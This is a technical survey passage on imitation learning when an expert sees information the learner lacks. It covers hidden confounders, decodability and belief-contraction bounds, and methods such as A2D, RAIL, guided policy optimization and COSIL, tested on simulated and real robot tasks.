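Medical records often include outcomes, but they may omit the reasons for a doctor's choice. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients who look alike on paper. Doctors gave a drug to half of them, and 80% of those recovered, compared with 60% of the others. If the doctors chose at random, the drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points. But the doctors may have withheld it from patients who seemed frail, without recording that they did so.

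The records don't show how the untreated patients would have done with the drug, or how the treated patients would have done without it. Without assumptions about why the doctors treated some patients and not others, we can conclude only that the overall recovery rate would be between 40% and 90% if everyone got the drug, and between 30% and 80% if nobody did.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the hidden influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose for simplicity that the drug works equally well for everyone, and that the untreated patients would have recovered $d$ percentage points less often than the treated ones under the same care. The drug's real effect is then $20-d$ points, so it helps patients if $d$ is below 20 and harms them if $d$ is above 20.

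That threshold is easier to judge when restated in terms of frailty. If frailty lowers the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, it must be 40 points more common among the untreated to cancel the drug's apparent benefit, for example 60% of untreated patients and 20% of treated ones. If it lowers recovery by 25 points, the imbalance would have to be 80 points. If it lowers recovery by less than 20 points, no imbalance would be large enough. A doctor who knows the ward can say whether such numbers are plausible. If age is the strongest recorded factor and accounts for a difference of only five points, frailty would have to account for four times as much to cancel the benefit.

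The analysis gives a threshold but cannot show whether the true value is above or below it. It also becomes less informative over a course of treatment, because the influence of a hidden reason can compound. If a hidden reason makes a choice at most 1.2 times as likely at each decision, it can make a particular sequence of ten choices about six times as likely ($1.2^{10}\approx6.2$).

### When the hidden mix of cases changes

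A learner can be misled when the old records omit a fact the expert used, even if the learner can see that fact itself. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study this case in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a hospital may start measuring frailty after years of not recording it. The learner then knows each patient's frailty, but the demonstrations don't show how the expert used it.

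Suppose 70% of the patients in the records got treatment 1 and the rest got treatment 2, and that patients of the same type always got the same treatment. Suppose also that 70% of today's patients are robust. If that share has not changed, the robust patients in the records must have got treatment 1. But if only 30% of the earlier patients were robust, they must have got treatment 2, and a learner that assumed the share was unchanged would give every patient the wrong treatment.

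Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the context doesn't affect what happens next and the mix of contexts may have shifted, two opposite expert policies can produce identical records. Each can be the best possible policy under one reward and the worst possible under another, so the records are useless for imitation without further information. If the context does affect what happens next, the records contain clues about it. Frail patients, for instance, may respond in a recognisable way that helps identify them.

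Imitation is also feasible when the reward doesn't depend on the context. A learner that visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert did in the records then earns the same reward.

In a simulated recommendation service, a learner trained on 100 expert episodes did as well as possible when the mix of users was unchanged. Its performance fell as the mix shifted, and it learned a catastrophic policy when the new mix was the reverse of the old one. Judged by its training objective, this policy still looked close to optimal. The researchers deliberately chose extreme shifts and don't claim they are realistic.

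Access to rewards in the environment solves the problem. One algorithm learns from reward and reweights whole recorded episodes so that they resemble the learner's current cases. It was tested on four simulated care tasks, in which a robot feeds, dresses or bathes a patient or gives them a drink. In all four, using the recordings gave better results than learning from reward alone, even without the reweighting.

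### Is the graph just another guess?

Most of these results require someone to supply a graph first. One objection is that this replaces an unknown hidden cause with an untested assumption about it. Kumor and colleagues accept that the graph must come from outside the recordings, and call this a fundamental requirement for any agent that faces hidden variables.

The data can rule out some graphs. If a graph implies that two recorded variables are unrelated once a third is fixed, and the recordings show that they are still related, the graph is wrong. But the motorway example has two graphs that can't be distinguished using any amount of footage. The tail light affects the score in only one of them, and the footage records neither the light nor the score, so both graphs allow exactly the same recordings. Imitation is guaranteed to work under one graph, but under the other the imitator's score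 can fall to 0.5. Choosing between the graphs requires knowledge of driving.

Ordinary cloning also makes this kind of assumption, because it treats every available input as safe and every missing one as irrelevant. Drawing a graph at least lets others see the assumption and challenge it. The graph can still be wrong, and Tagor and colleagues warn that omitting a single arrow from a hidden cause to the action can lead to choosing the wrong inputs and learning a biased policy. They regard learning the graph from data as an open problem.

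An engineer can draw several plausible graphs and apply the criterion to each. If the same inputs pass under every graph, it does not matter which graph is right. If they pass under only some, comparing those graphs with the others shows which variable is worth recording. On the motorway, for example, a few cars with forward-facing cameras could record the tail lights that the drones miss.

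## How much is lost when the hidden state can mostly be inferred?

A learner that can nearly always infer the hidden state may lose almost nothing or a great deal by copying the expert. The loss depends mainly on whether its remaining uncertainty fades over the episode or returns at every step, and on how much harm a wrong action does.

### When copying loses nothing

Warrington and colleagues define the case in which copying is exact. An expert's policy and a learner's policy are an identifiable pair if

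$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,h)\sim d_{\pi_L}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_L(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big]=0,$$

where the situations come from the learner's own episodes. In every situation it reaches, the learner then takes each action exactly as often as the expert would. It doesn't need to know the whole state, only the part that affects the expert's action.

A task is identifiable if every optimal expert forms such a pair with its implicit policy, the averaged policy that imitation produces. Warrington and colleagues prove that on these tasks, interactive imitation of any optimal expert converges to an optimal feasible policy, which gets as much reward as the expert. The proof assumes exact updates and a model flexible enough to represent the policies involved.

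The condition is strong because it excludes every task in which the missing information has any value, including Frozen Lake and Tiger Door. It also excludes some tasks in which the learner loses nothing by lacking that information, such as the earlier case of two equally good paths, where the learner cannot predict which one the expert will choose. Warrington and colleagues consider the condition unlikely to hold in practice.

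Nearly meeting the condition doesn't by itself guarantee good performance, because the divergence doesn't measure how many points a mistake loses. Suppose a hidden hazard lies on the right in one episode out of 1,000, and the expert turns left only in that episode. A learner that copies the expert's average behavior turns left 0.1% of the time, and its divergence from the expert is only 0.008. If hitting the hazard means losing a million points, the learner still loses about 1,000 points per episode on average.

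### What seeing the state saves during training

Despite these limits, training on the hidden state can greatly reduce both the experience and the computing needed. Cai and colleagues show by counterexample that copying can fail even with informative observations and unlimited data, but they also identify a class of tasks in which it works efficiently.

They call this requirement the deterministic filter condition. A filter is the rule that updates the learner's belief about the state after each action and observation. Under the condition, if the learner is certain of the previous state, its action and the next observation must leave it certain of the new one. This covers tasks in which each observation identifies the state, and tasks in which the last $k$ observations and actions identify it together. When the condition holds, distillation finds a nearly optimal policy, and the number of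 episodes and computing steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The same tasks can be far harder without access to the state. A learner that needs $k$ steps to identify the state and has $A$ actions to choose from may need on the order of $A^k$ episodes, or about a million with four actions and ten steps. This is like opening a combination lock that gives no sign of progress until the last digit. An expert that sees the state can tell after each digit whether it was right, so the learner only has to predict the expert's actions from its own observations.

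Privileged information also helps in some tasks where copying fails. Cai and colleagues study observable POMDPs, in which different beliefs always lead to measurably different observations. Without privileged information, the best known methods need a quasi-polynomial number of episodes, which grows faster than any power of the problem's size but slower than an exponential. With it, Cai and colleagues' method needs only a polynomial number, although its computation time is still quasi-polynomial. The method learns from reward rather than by copying an expert's actions, and it uses the hidden states to train its estimates of beliefs and values.

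### Decodability error

Real robots rarely satisfy either condition exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* therefore measures how far the learner is from certainty. The decodability error at step $t$ is

$$\varepsilon^{\text{dec}}_t=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_s b_t(s)\big],$$

where $b_t$ is the correct belief given the whole history. If the most probable state has a probability of 99%, the error is 1%.

Suppose the learner acts on an approximate belief $\tilde b_t$, and the rewards in an episode always add up to between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the imitation gap then satisfies

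$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_L)\;\le\;2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon^{\text{dec}}_t\;+\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\|b_t-\tilde b_t\|_1\big].$$

The first sum measures the uncertainty that remains even with a correct belief. The second adds up the absolute differences between the correct belief and the learner's, which may be wrong because the learner remembers only a few observations.

The factor of 2 arises because a learner that copies the expert's average behavior is in effect drawing a state at random from its belief and doing what the expert would do there. If the most probable state has a probability of 99%, the real state and the drawn state each differ from it 1% of the time, so they differ from each other at most 2% of the time.

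Small errors add up quickly. With 100 steps, a correct belief and a decodability error of 1% per step, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. An error of 0.05% per step gives a useful bound of 0.1.

Limiting the total reward to the range from 0 to 1 rules out arbitrarily large losses, but a rare disaster can still cause a large average loss. If the worst episode scores a million points below the best, a bound of 0.1 on this scale allows an average loss of 100,000 points.

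### Belief contraction

Reinforcement learning without privileged information depends on a different quantity. In the usual version, called frame-stacking, the policy receives the last $k$ observations as if they were the state. The belief contraction error measures what this short window misses:

$$\varepsilon^{\text{con}}_t(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|b_t-b^{(k)}_t\|_1\big].$$

Here $b^{(k)}_t$ is the belief of an observer who considered all states equally likely $k$ steps ago and has seen only the observations and actions since then.

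Either error can be large while the other is zero. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and the learner never gets a clue about which side is up. The decodability error is 50%, but the contraction error is zero because a longer memory would not help. If the learner instead sees the coin once, at the start, its decodability error with a full memory is zero, but with a short memory window the contraction error becomes large once that observation drops out of the window.

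An agent that learns from reward can do well in the first case because it looks for the best action under uncertainty. Distillation has trouble there if the expert's action depends on the coin. When the learner has a short window, the guarantee for distillation requires both errors to be small, while the guarantee for reinforcement learning requires only a small contraction error and observations that help to distinguish the states. However, the reinforcement learning algorithm that *To Distill or Decide?* analyses needs computation that grows exponentially with the length of the window.

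### A sensor that sometimes fails

To compare the two errors, the paper introduces the perturbed Block MDP. In an ordinary Block MDP, each observation can come from only one state, so a single observation reveals the state. In the perturbed version, this holds with probability $1-\delta$, and otherwise the observation can be anything. One example is a camera whose view is occasionally blocked.

With $S$ possible states, the contraction error is at most $2\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{k/2}$, whether or not the state changes at random. For a failure rate $\delta$ of 1% and 100 states, the bound is 0.45 with $k = 3$ observations and 0.01 with $k = 6$. Longer windows therefore help reinforcement learning in any such task.

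How well the learner can infer the hidden state depends on how that state changes. Suppose there are two equally likely states and a sensor that reports the wrong one 1% of the time. The table below, calculated for this example, compares a state that stays fixed with one that changes at random before each reading.

| Reading | Decodability error, fixed state | Decodability error, random state |
|---|---|---|
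| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| Sum over 100 readings | 0.021 | 1 |
| Bound on the imitation gap | 0.04 | 2 |

When the state is fixed, each reading adds to the evidence from earlier ones. The second reading alone doesn't help because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, but the third can break the tie. When the state changes at random, old readings give no information about the current state, and the learner's doubt never falls below 1%.

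The same reasoning works for a state that changes, as long as each action has a predictable effect, because the learner can update what it knows about the state after each action. For deterministic dynamics, the paper proves that distillation with a window of $k$ observations loses at most a constant times $\delta$, plus $2T\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{k/2}$. The constant does not depend on the episode's length, and a longer window shrinks the second term. The proof uses a version of interactive imitation that takes random actions for $k$ steps before asking for the expert's label, so that the learner's own recent actions don't serve as false evidence.

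The theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a way to calculate a loss. Its proof uses a constant of 1,728, so the sensor must fail less than about once in 1,728 readings for the theorem to guarantee that doubt fades over time. The table shows that doubt can fade at much higher failure rates.

### What random dynamics cost in reward

The paper's counterexample for random dynamics is the two-state sensor with the state changing at random at every step. The expert sees the state and always takes the matching action, which earns $1/T$. A learner with only the sensor has at most a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of matching the expert throughout a 100-step episode, however many past readings it uses.

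This result describes behaviour, and the loss of reward is much smaller. The best feasible policy follows the sensor and earns 0.99 on average. The imitator copies the expert's actions in proportion to its belief, so it follows the sensor only 99% of the time and earns 0.98. Reinforcement learning can easily find the best feasible policy here because each step is a separate choice with an immediate reward.

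The gap grows if mistakes have lasting consequences. In a talk on *To Distill or Decide?*, Yuda Song, its first author, pointed out that adding a state the learner can never leave makes the loss grow with episode length. Suppose the first wrong action ends all further reward. Over 100 steps, the expert still earns 1, the best feasible policy averages about 0.63, and the imitator averages about 0.43.

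The imitator could close this particular gap by always taking its most probable action, though that rule still fails when the stakes are unequal.

### Walking robots with and without motor noise

*To Distill or Decide?* tested these ideas in simulation on a two-legged walker that had to run, and on a dog and a humanoid that had to walk. An expert trained on the full state was distilled, by behavioural cloning or by DAgger, into a policy that received only the last three images. For comparison, another policy was trained on the same images directly from reward. Each experiment was run five times.

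They first checked whether a network could recover the state from the images. They trained it on 2,000 expert episodes and tested it on another 100, giving it up to five images at a time. The errors were largest at the start of an episode. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, the error was 0.006 for the left elbow's angle but 0.82 for one of the left ankle's angular velocities, and a walking robot needs to know both. This suggests that the images leave real uncertainty about the state, but it doesn't prove this, since a better network or a record of past actions might reduce the error.

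The simulated dynamics were deterministic in the first comparison. DAgger performed best on all three robots and took less time than reinforcement learning. Cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid.

The researchers also varied episode length from 50 to 450 steps. Cloning's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, grew strongly with length, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks, but their learner saw everything the expert saw. The comparison suggests that errors compound more because the learner can't represent the expert's policy than because it has too few demonstrations.

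For the second comparison, the researchers added random noise to every motor command, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger and outperformed it at the higher levels. Increasing the window from two images to four did not help DAgger. It sometimes helped reinforcement learning but made training take longer.

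This pattern agrees with the theory, but the evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. The researchers estimated belief contraction by comparing networks that saw two to five images with one that saw ten. The difference fell only slightly as the number of images rose from two to five, and motor noise barely affected it. The dog had the largest estimated error of the three robots, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible performance on it. These estimates came from the expert's episodes and assumed bell-shaped beliefs, so they may be poor measures of contraction.

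### Why a noisier expert can be easier to copy

Decodability error can overstate the problem because it also counts harmless doubts, those that have no effect on the expert's action. The paper therefore defines an action-prediction error,

$$\varepsilon^{\text{act}}_t=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\max_a\sum_s b_t(s)\,\pi_E(a\mid s)\Big],$$

which can replace the decodability error in the bound. For an expert that never randomises, it is never larger. Unlike decodability error, it depends on the expert, so an engineer can lower it by training a different one.

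Training the expert with extra motor noise is one way to reduce the loss. Suppose steering angles from 0 to 10 degrees are safe in one state and angles from 4 to 14 degrees are safe in another. An expert with precise steering might choose 1 degree in the first state and 13 in the second. If a learner confuses the states and copies the wrong choice, it leaves the safe range.

If noise can shift the steering by up to 4 degrees either way, the expert has to aim between 4 and 6 degrees in the first state and between 8 and 10 in the second. If the learner steers precisely, all those angles are safe in both states, so it can confuse the states without harm. But if the noise exceeds 5 degrees, no angle is reliably safe, and the expert's choices may start to differ again.

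The researchers trained experts for the dog and the humanoid at five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, then distilled each one with DAgger in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise had lower action-prediction errors and produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

When the learner's environment had no noise, the advantage disappeared, and the best expert to copy was the one trained without noise. The researchers describe the method as a proof of concept and do not claim that noise always makes an expert easier to copy. Other ways of changing the expert account more directly for what the learner cannot see.

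### Does the difficulty of the task matter more?

In *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning from visual inputs with interactive distillation from an expert that sees the state, across 16 tasks from three benchmarks.

Distillation had significant advantages on the hard tasks and gave more consistent results, but it was not better everywhere. It often took less time to train, though the reduction in the experience it needed was less pronounced. According to *To Distill or Decide?*, Mu and colleagues classified a task as easy or hard by how quickly ordinary reinforcement learning converged on it.

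The two studies are compatible. A task can be hard for reinforcement learning because its images are complicated, even if they reveal the state. Distillation should do well on such a task, since the expert never has to learn from images. When the dynamics are random, however, the expert may use information that the learner cannot recover. The noisy humanoid has both problems, so neither a task's difficulty nor its randomness alone is enough to choose a method.

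### What an engineer can check in advance

Decodability error is easiest to estimate in a simulator, because the simulator records the hidden state. If the states are discrete, an engineer can train a classifier to predict the current state from the history. The decodability error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, so the trained classifier's error rate on enough new episodes gives an upper estimate. Those episodes should come from the learner, since the expert may avoid situations where the state is hardest to identify.

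Joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so the probability of guessing them exactly is usually zero, and the definition gives an error of 1 even if the learner's guesses are very close. The theorems in *To Distill or Decide?* cover only discrete states, and its robot experiments use squared prediction error instead. An engineer can also measure the squared error in predicting the expert's actions. This is usually more relevant to the choice of expert, though the average error can be small even if there is a rare, serious mistake.

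Without a record of the state, an engineer can still run some checks, though none reveals the correct belief. One is to compare policies with short and long windows. Another is to repeat the same commands from the same apparent starting position. If the results vary widely, either the motion is random or the starting positions differed in some hidden way. If a human expert can label the learner's episodes, the engineer can also measure how well the learner predicts the expert's actions.

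The most direct test is to train both kinds of policy in the simulator and compare their returns. But the result applies to the real machine only if the simulator has similar randomness. A simulator with perfectly repeatable motors may make distillation look better than it would be on a robot with noisy motors, so repeating the comparison at several noise levels is worthwhile.

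## How can training be changed so that the learner can follow?

Engineers can change the expert so that it demonstrates behavior the learner can carry out. If the expert can't change, the learner needs a reward as well as demonstrations so that it can detect where copying goes wrong. Engineers can also drop imitation and use privileged information only to judge how well the learner is doing.

### Training the expert on the learner's reward

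Warrington and colleagues propose adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), which trains the expert and the learner together. Each round has three steps:

1. The expert and the learner share control of the agent while the algorithm records what happens. The expert's share soon falls to zero.
2. The algorithm changes the expert to raise the reward that the learner would earn by imitating it.
3. The learner imitates the changed expert, as in DAgger.

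The second step is the new one. It changes the expert's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi_L(a\mid h)}\;Q^{\pi_L}(h,a)\;\nabla\log\pi_E(a\mid s)\right],$$

where the learner chose the action $a$ and the fraction corrects for the expert's different preferences. $Q^{\pi_L}(h,a)$ is the return the learner can expect after taking that action. It depends on the learner's history, not on the hidden state, so an action has the same value in every state the learner cannot tell apart.

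On the frozen lake, a learner that cannot see the weak ice gets a higher average return from the shore route than from the direct line. A2D trains the expert on these averages, even in episodes where the expert can see that the direct line is safe. The expert therefore learns to take the shore route every time, which the learner can copy.

If every update is exact, A2D converges to a best feasible policy. The proof assumes that some expert's actions, averaged over the hidden states, give that policy. An expert who acts only on the current state may not meet this condition. In the tiger problem described earlier, listening does not move the tiger. Unless the state also records that the agent has listened, the expert sees the same state before and after listening, so it cannot listen once and then open a door.

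In practice, A2D estimates values from sampled episodes, which can bias the expert's updates, but Warrington and colleagues report that the bias is small in most environments. Across 20 random seeds, A2D reliably found the best feasible policy in Frozen Lake and Tiger Door. It needed about as many interactions as reinforcement learning did to train an agent that saw the full state. The divergence between expert and learner rose at first, as the expert learned to use its extra information, then fell towards zero.

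### The child behind the truck

Warrington and colleagues also tested A2D in a driving simulator, on the parked-truck scene described earlier. The child is present in half the trials and runs out at varying speeds. The hand-written expert slows near the truck if the child is present and otherwise drives at the speed limit. The learner receives only a greyscale image from a front camera.

A learner trained by plain imitation approached the truck at speed and braked only once the child came into view, which was often too late. A2D improved the expert by trial and error, and the expert learned to slow down whether or not a child was there. This made training take longer, but the learner earned more reward and avoided collisions. Reinforcement learning directly from the camera image was slow and unreliable, and its policies often hit the child.

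This demonstrates the method clearly, but only in one simulated scene where the danger is very common. If the child appeared in one trip out of 10,000, a training run of 10,000 trips would include the child only once on average, giving A2D little evidence that slowing down was worthwhile.

### Penalising what the learner cannot copy

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, keep the expert's own reward but subtract a penalty when the learner would act differently. The expert maximises

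$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_L(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in their derivation. The penalty encourages the expert to avoid situations where the two policies disagree, and it pulls the expert's choice in each situation towards the learner's.

Computing the penalty at every step would normally require generating a camera image each time, which is slow. Messikommer and colleagues avoid this with a third network, which predicts the learner's action from the expert's inputs. They generate images for only a sample of situations and use those images to train the learner and keep the third network up to date.

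In Messikommer and colleagues' maze, the expert can tell a safe path from lava but the learner cannot. An ordinary expert takes the shortcut, while the penalised expert walks around the outside. In a simulated drawer-opening task, the penalised expert moves a robot arm so that it blocks less of the camera's view. In a drone task, it turns the camera to face forward so that the learner can see obstacles. Messikommer and colleagues report that the learners succeeded notably more often in all three tasks.

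They justify the penalty with a known bound on the imitation gap,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_L)\le\frac{2\sqrt2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the average divergence in the situations the expert visits and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. The bound is a reason to reduce the divergence, but it is a poor guide to how large the penalty should be. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the gap can never exceed 200, and the bound falls below 200 only if $\epsilon$ is less than 0.00005.

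In Tiger Door, the weight $\lambda$ determines whether the expert presses the button. An expert who goes straight to the goal makes one move the learner can't predict, the turn left or right, and the divergence at that step is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Pressing the button first removes this divergence but lowers the return by 4 points, so the expert presses it only if $\lambda$ is above about 5.8. Making the hazard ten times worse would not change this threshold, because the expert never hits the hazard.

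A very large weight would work in principle, since the expert would then be trained for the highest return among policies the learner can copy. But early in training, it would also keep the expert's policy close to that of a learner that has learned almost nothing.

### A guide that keeps returning to the learner

In *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) use as the expert a guide whose policy always stays close to the learner's. The guide collects experience and improves its policy using the reward and the full state. The learner then imitates the guide. Before the next round, they reset the guide to the learner's policy, so the guide again acts the same way in states that the learner can't tell apart.

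Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two doors. A prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and is worth 2 points behind the left and 1 point behind the right. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the correct door. A learner that copies this expert picks a door at random and averages 0.75 points, although always choosing the left door would average 1.

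The guide corrects the error as follows, using numbers calculated for this example. Both policies start at 50% for each door. One update raises the guide's chance of choosing left to 69% when the prize is on the left, and lowers it to 40% when the prize is on the right. The first change is larger because the left prize is worth more. The learner copies the average, which is 55% left. The guide then resets to the learner's 55% in both cases, and the next round raises the learner's chance of choosing left again. If the guide did not reset, it would soon choose the correct door every time, and the learner would go back to guessing.

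This works because the guide's small improvements reflect how much is at stake in each choice, whereas a finished expert's choices do not. Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable kind of exact update, the learner's policy changes just as it would if it learned directly from reward. But the learner only has to imitate, because the guide, which sees the state, does the difficult trial-and-error learning.

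In their practical versions, the guide stays within a set distance of the learner instead of returning all the way to it, so the guide can still collect better experience. If the learner falls behind, it also trains on the reward directly. Li and colleagues report significant gains over earlier methods in noisy robot-control tasks and in tests of memory, but the equivalence proof does not strictly cover these versions.

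### Hiding what only the expert can see

Engineers can also remove an expert's private inputs by hand, if they know which ones the learner cannot recover. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, try to do this automatically. One network encodes the expert's observation as a list of numbers, $z^E$, and another encodes the learner's as $z^L$. Training compares $N$ pairs of observations, each pair from a single moment, and minimises

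$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{\exp(z_i^E\cdot z_i^L/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_i^E\cdot z_j^L/\tau)},$$

together with the same expression with the two roles swapped. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the comparison separates the pairs.

The task is to match the expert's view of a moment to the learner's view of the same moment. Information that only the expert has does not help with the matching, so the encoding tends to leave it out. A second loss term pushes the two encodings of a moment closer together, and a third keeps changes in the encoding from disrupting the policy.

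A single policy learns from reward using the expert's encoding. To deploy it, the engineer replaces that encoding with the learner's. The reward must not train the encoders, because the expert's encoding would then include private information again, since that information raises the expert's reward. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward train the encoders in one task, the expert still succeeded every time, but the learner's success rate fell from 100% to 28%.

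RAIL was tested in four simulated tasks. In Corners, the agent must find the target corner of a grid, which only the expert knows. In TunnelVision, the expert sees every neighbouring square but the learner sees only the three in front of it. In CollectHealth, the agent collects boxes in a room and sees through a camera with a limited view. QuarterCheetah is a control task in which the learner sees masked images. The table gives success rates for the first three tasks and average returns for the last, each from five training runs.

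| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Penalised expert | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Direct reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

When the learner received the same information as the expert, all the imitation methods matched or approached the expert. This supports the view that missing information caused the methods' failures. In Corners, attempts to read the target from the expert's encoding succeeded 25.4% of the time, where chance is 25%, while attempts to read the agent's own position always succeeded.

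Direct reinforcement learning also solved the two grid tasks perfectly, so RAIL's advantage in final performance appears only when the learner has to work from images. That makes sense, because an expert without the private information faces the same decision problem as the learner, but with simpler inputs.

Mammadov and colleagues do not guarantee that the encoding removes all private information. It is also unclear whether the two encoders should share layers. In RAIL they share some, and separating them cut success in TunnelVision to 60%. But a related method, which the same researchers describe in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), used separate encoders and scored 100% on that task.

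### Blindfolding a human expert

Engineers can limit what a human expert sees during demonstrations, even though an algorithm cannot retrain the expert. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of each task from the people demonstrating it. In two maze-based video games, players saw only their immediate surroundings. In a task with a real robot, people steered the arm using its cameras to insert a peg into a hole whose shape the researchers had masked. The recordings used for training kept the unmasked view.

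Here the learner sees more than the expert did, which reverses the usual asymmetry. The aim was to help the learner with unfamiliar tasks. An expert who sees the whole maze walks straight to the goal, and a learner who copies this expert may memorise a separate route for each maze. A blindfolded expert has to search, and searching also works in other mazes.

Zisselman and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants, the learner's average shortfall from the best policy for each task is at most about

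$$RH\left(\mathcal E_{\text{gen}}+\mathcal E_{\text{opt}}+\sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\log(|A|/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

$R$ is the most reward an optimal policy can get, $H$ is the length of an episode, $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations of each. $|A|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of possible actions and policies, and $\delta$ sets the bound's confidence level. The blindfold reduces $I$, the amount of information about the specific task that reaches the expert's decisions. Cutting $I$ to a quarter halves the term that contains it, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks.

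Blindfolding the expert can increase $\mathcal E_{\text{gen}}$, which measures how often the blindfolded expert departs from an optimal policy. $\mathcal E_{\text{opt}}$ is the training error. If the only reward is for finishing, $\mathcal E_{\text{gen}}$ can be zero even though the search takes longer. It is not zero if time matters or if the blindfold makes the task too hard.

For the video games, the researchers collected 20 demonstrations on each of 200 levels. Across ten training runs, learners that copied blindfolded players did significantly better on new levels than those that copied fully informed players. In the robot experiment, learning from blindfolded demonstrators also worked better.

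The same approach could help with missing sensors. A driver who steers using only the car's camera feed can't react to anything outside it, and would have to slow down near a parked truck. If the expert has exactly the learner's information, its actions also reveal nothing the learner lacks, so the learner's memory of past actions can't mislead it in the way described earlier. This approach needs no reward or simulator, but it does need new demonstrations.

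### Letting reward overrule a fixed expert

Sometimes the expert already exists and cannot change. For this case, Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, found that training by imitation first and by reward afterwards did poorly in all six of their robot and navigation tasks. Performance often dropped suddenly when the reward phase began, as the learner lost what it had copied. A fixed mixture of imitation and reward was often not much better than DAgger, because the best policy available to the learner agrees with the expert only in some situations.

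ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues proposed along with their analysis of policy averaging, changes the mixture from one situation to the next. It trains an auxiliary policy, $\pi_{\text{aux}}$, by imitation alone and uses it to measure how well anyone with the learner's information could copy the expert. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the loss in each situation is

$$w\,D(\pi_E,\pi_L)+(1-w)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}},\qquad w=\exp\big(-\alpha\,D(\pi_E,\pi_{\text{aux}})\big).$$

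$D$ measures the difference between two policies' actions, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly $w$ falls as that difference grows. Where the auxiliary policy matches the expert, $w$ is 1 and the learner only imitates. In Tiger Door, the auxiliary policy can only guess between left and right, so the difference there is 0.69. With $\alpha=4$, this lowers $w$ to 1/16, and the learner trains almost entirely on the reward.

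However, the formula can fail when an action is easy to copy but wrong for the learner. Suppose the way to the button branches off a corridor, and the expert always walks past this turning before going left or right at the end. In the corridor the auxiliary policy copies the expert perfectly, so $w$ is 1, the reward has no influence, and the learner walks past the turning too. It starts to learn from reward only at the end of the corridor, beyond the turning.

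Nguyen and colleagues' own method, cross-observability soft imitation learning (COSIL), has no auxiliary policy. The learner maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from the expert:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t-\alpha\,D(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi_L(\cdot\mid h_t))\big)\Big].$$

Messikommer and colleagues use nearly the same expression, but here the penalty applies to the learner instead of the expert. The algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ during training to keep the average difference near a chosen target. Because the penalty counts over the whole episode, the learner can also reduce it by reaching situations where it has enough information to match the expert, which further encourages it to gather information.

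In Car-Flag, one of the tests and a simple version of the problem, a car must reach a green flag that may be to its left or its right. It can find out which only by first visiting a blue flag, but the expert drives straight to the green one. COSIL did considerably better than ADVISOR on this task and two others, and about as well on the remaining three. The three where it did better appear to be those where copying the expert hurts performance the most.

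Nguyen and colleagues also transferred policies to a real robot arm, which had to find and pick up the movable one of two identical-looking blocks. COSIL succeeded in eight of ten attempts and ADVISOR in six. Both had succeeded in nine of ten in simulation, and the researchers expect similar success rates in a larger trial.

COSIL's performance depends on the target for the average difference, and the best target varies between tasks. In Car-Flag, COSIL was stable for about half of the seven values tested. In the RAIL comparison, it succeeded in 28% of attempts in Corners, 8% in CollectHealth and none in TunnelVision, far below direct reinforcement learning. These results probably understate how well COSIL can perform, because the comparison used a single target of 0.5, whereas Nguyen and colleagues searched for the best target in each task.

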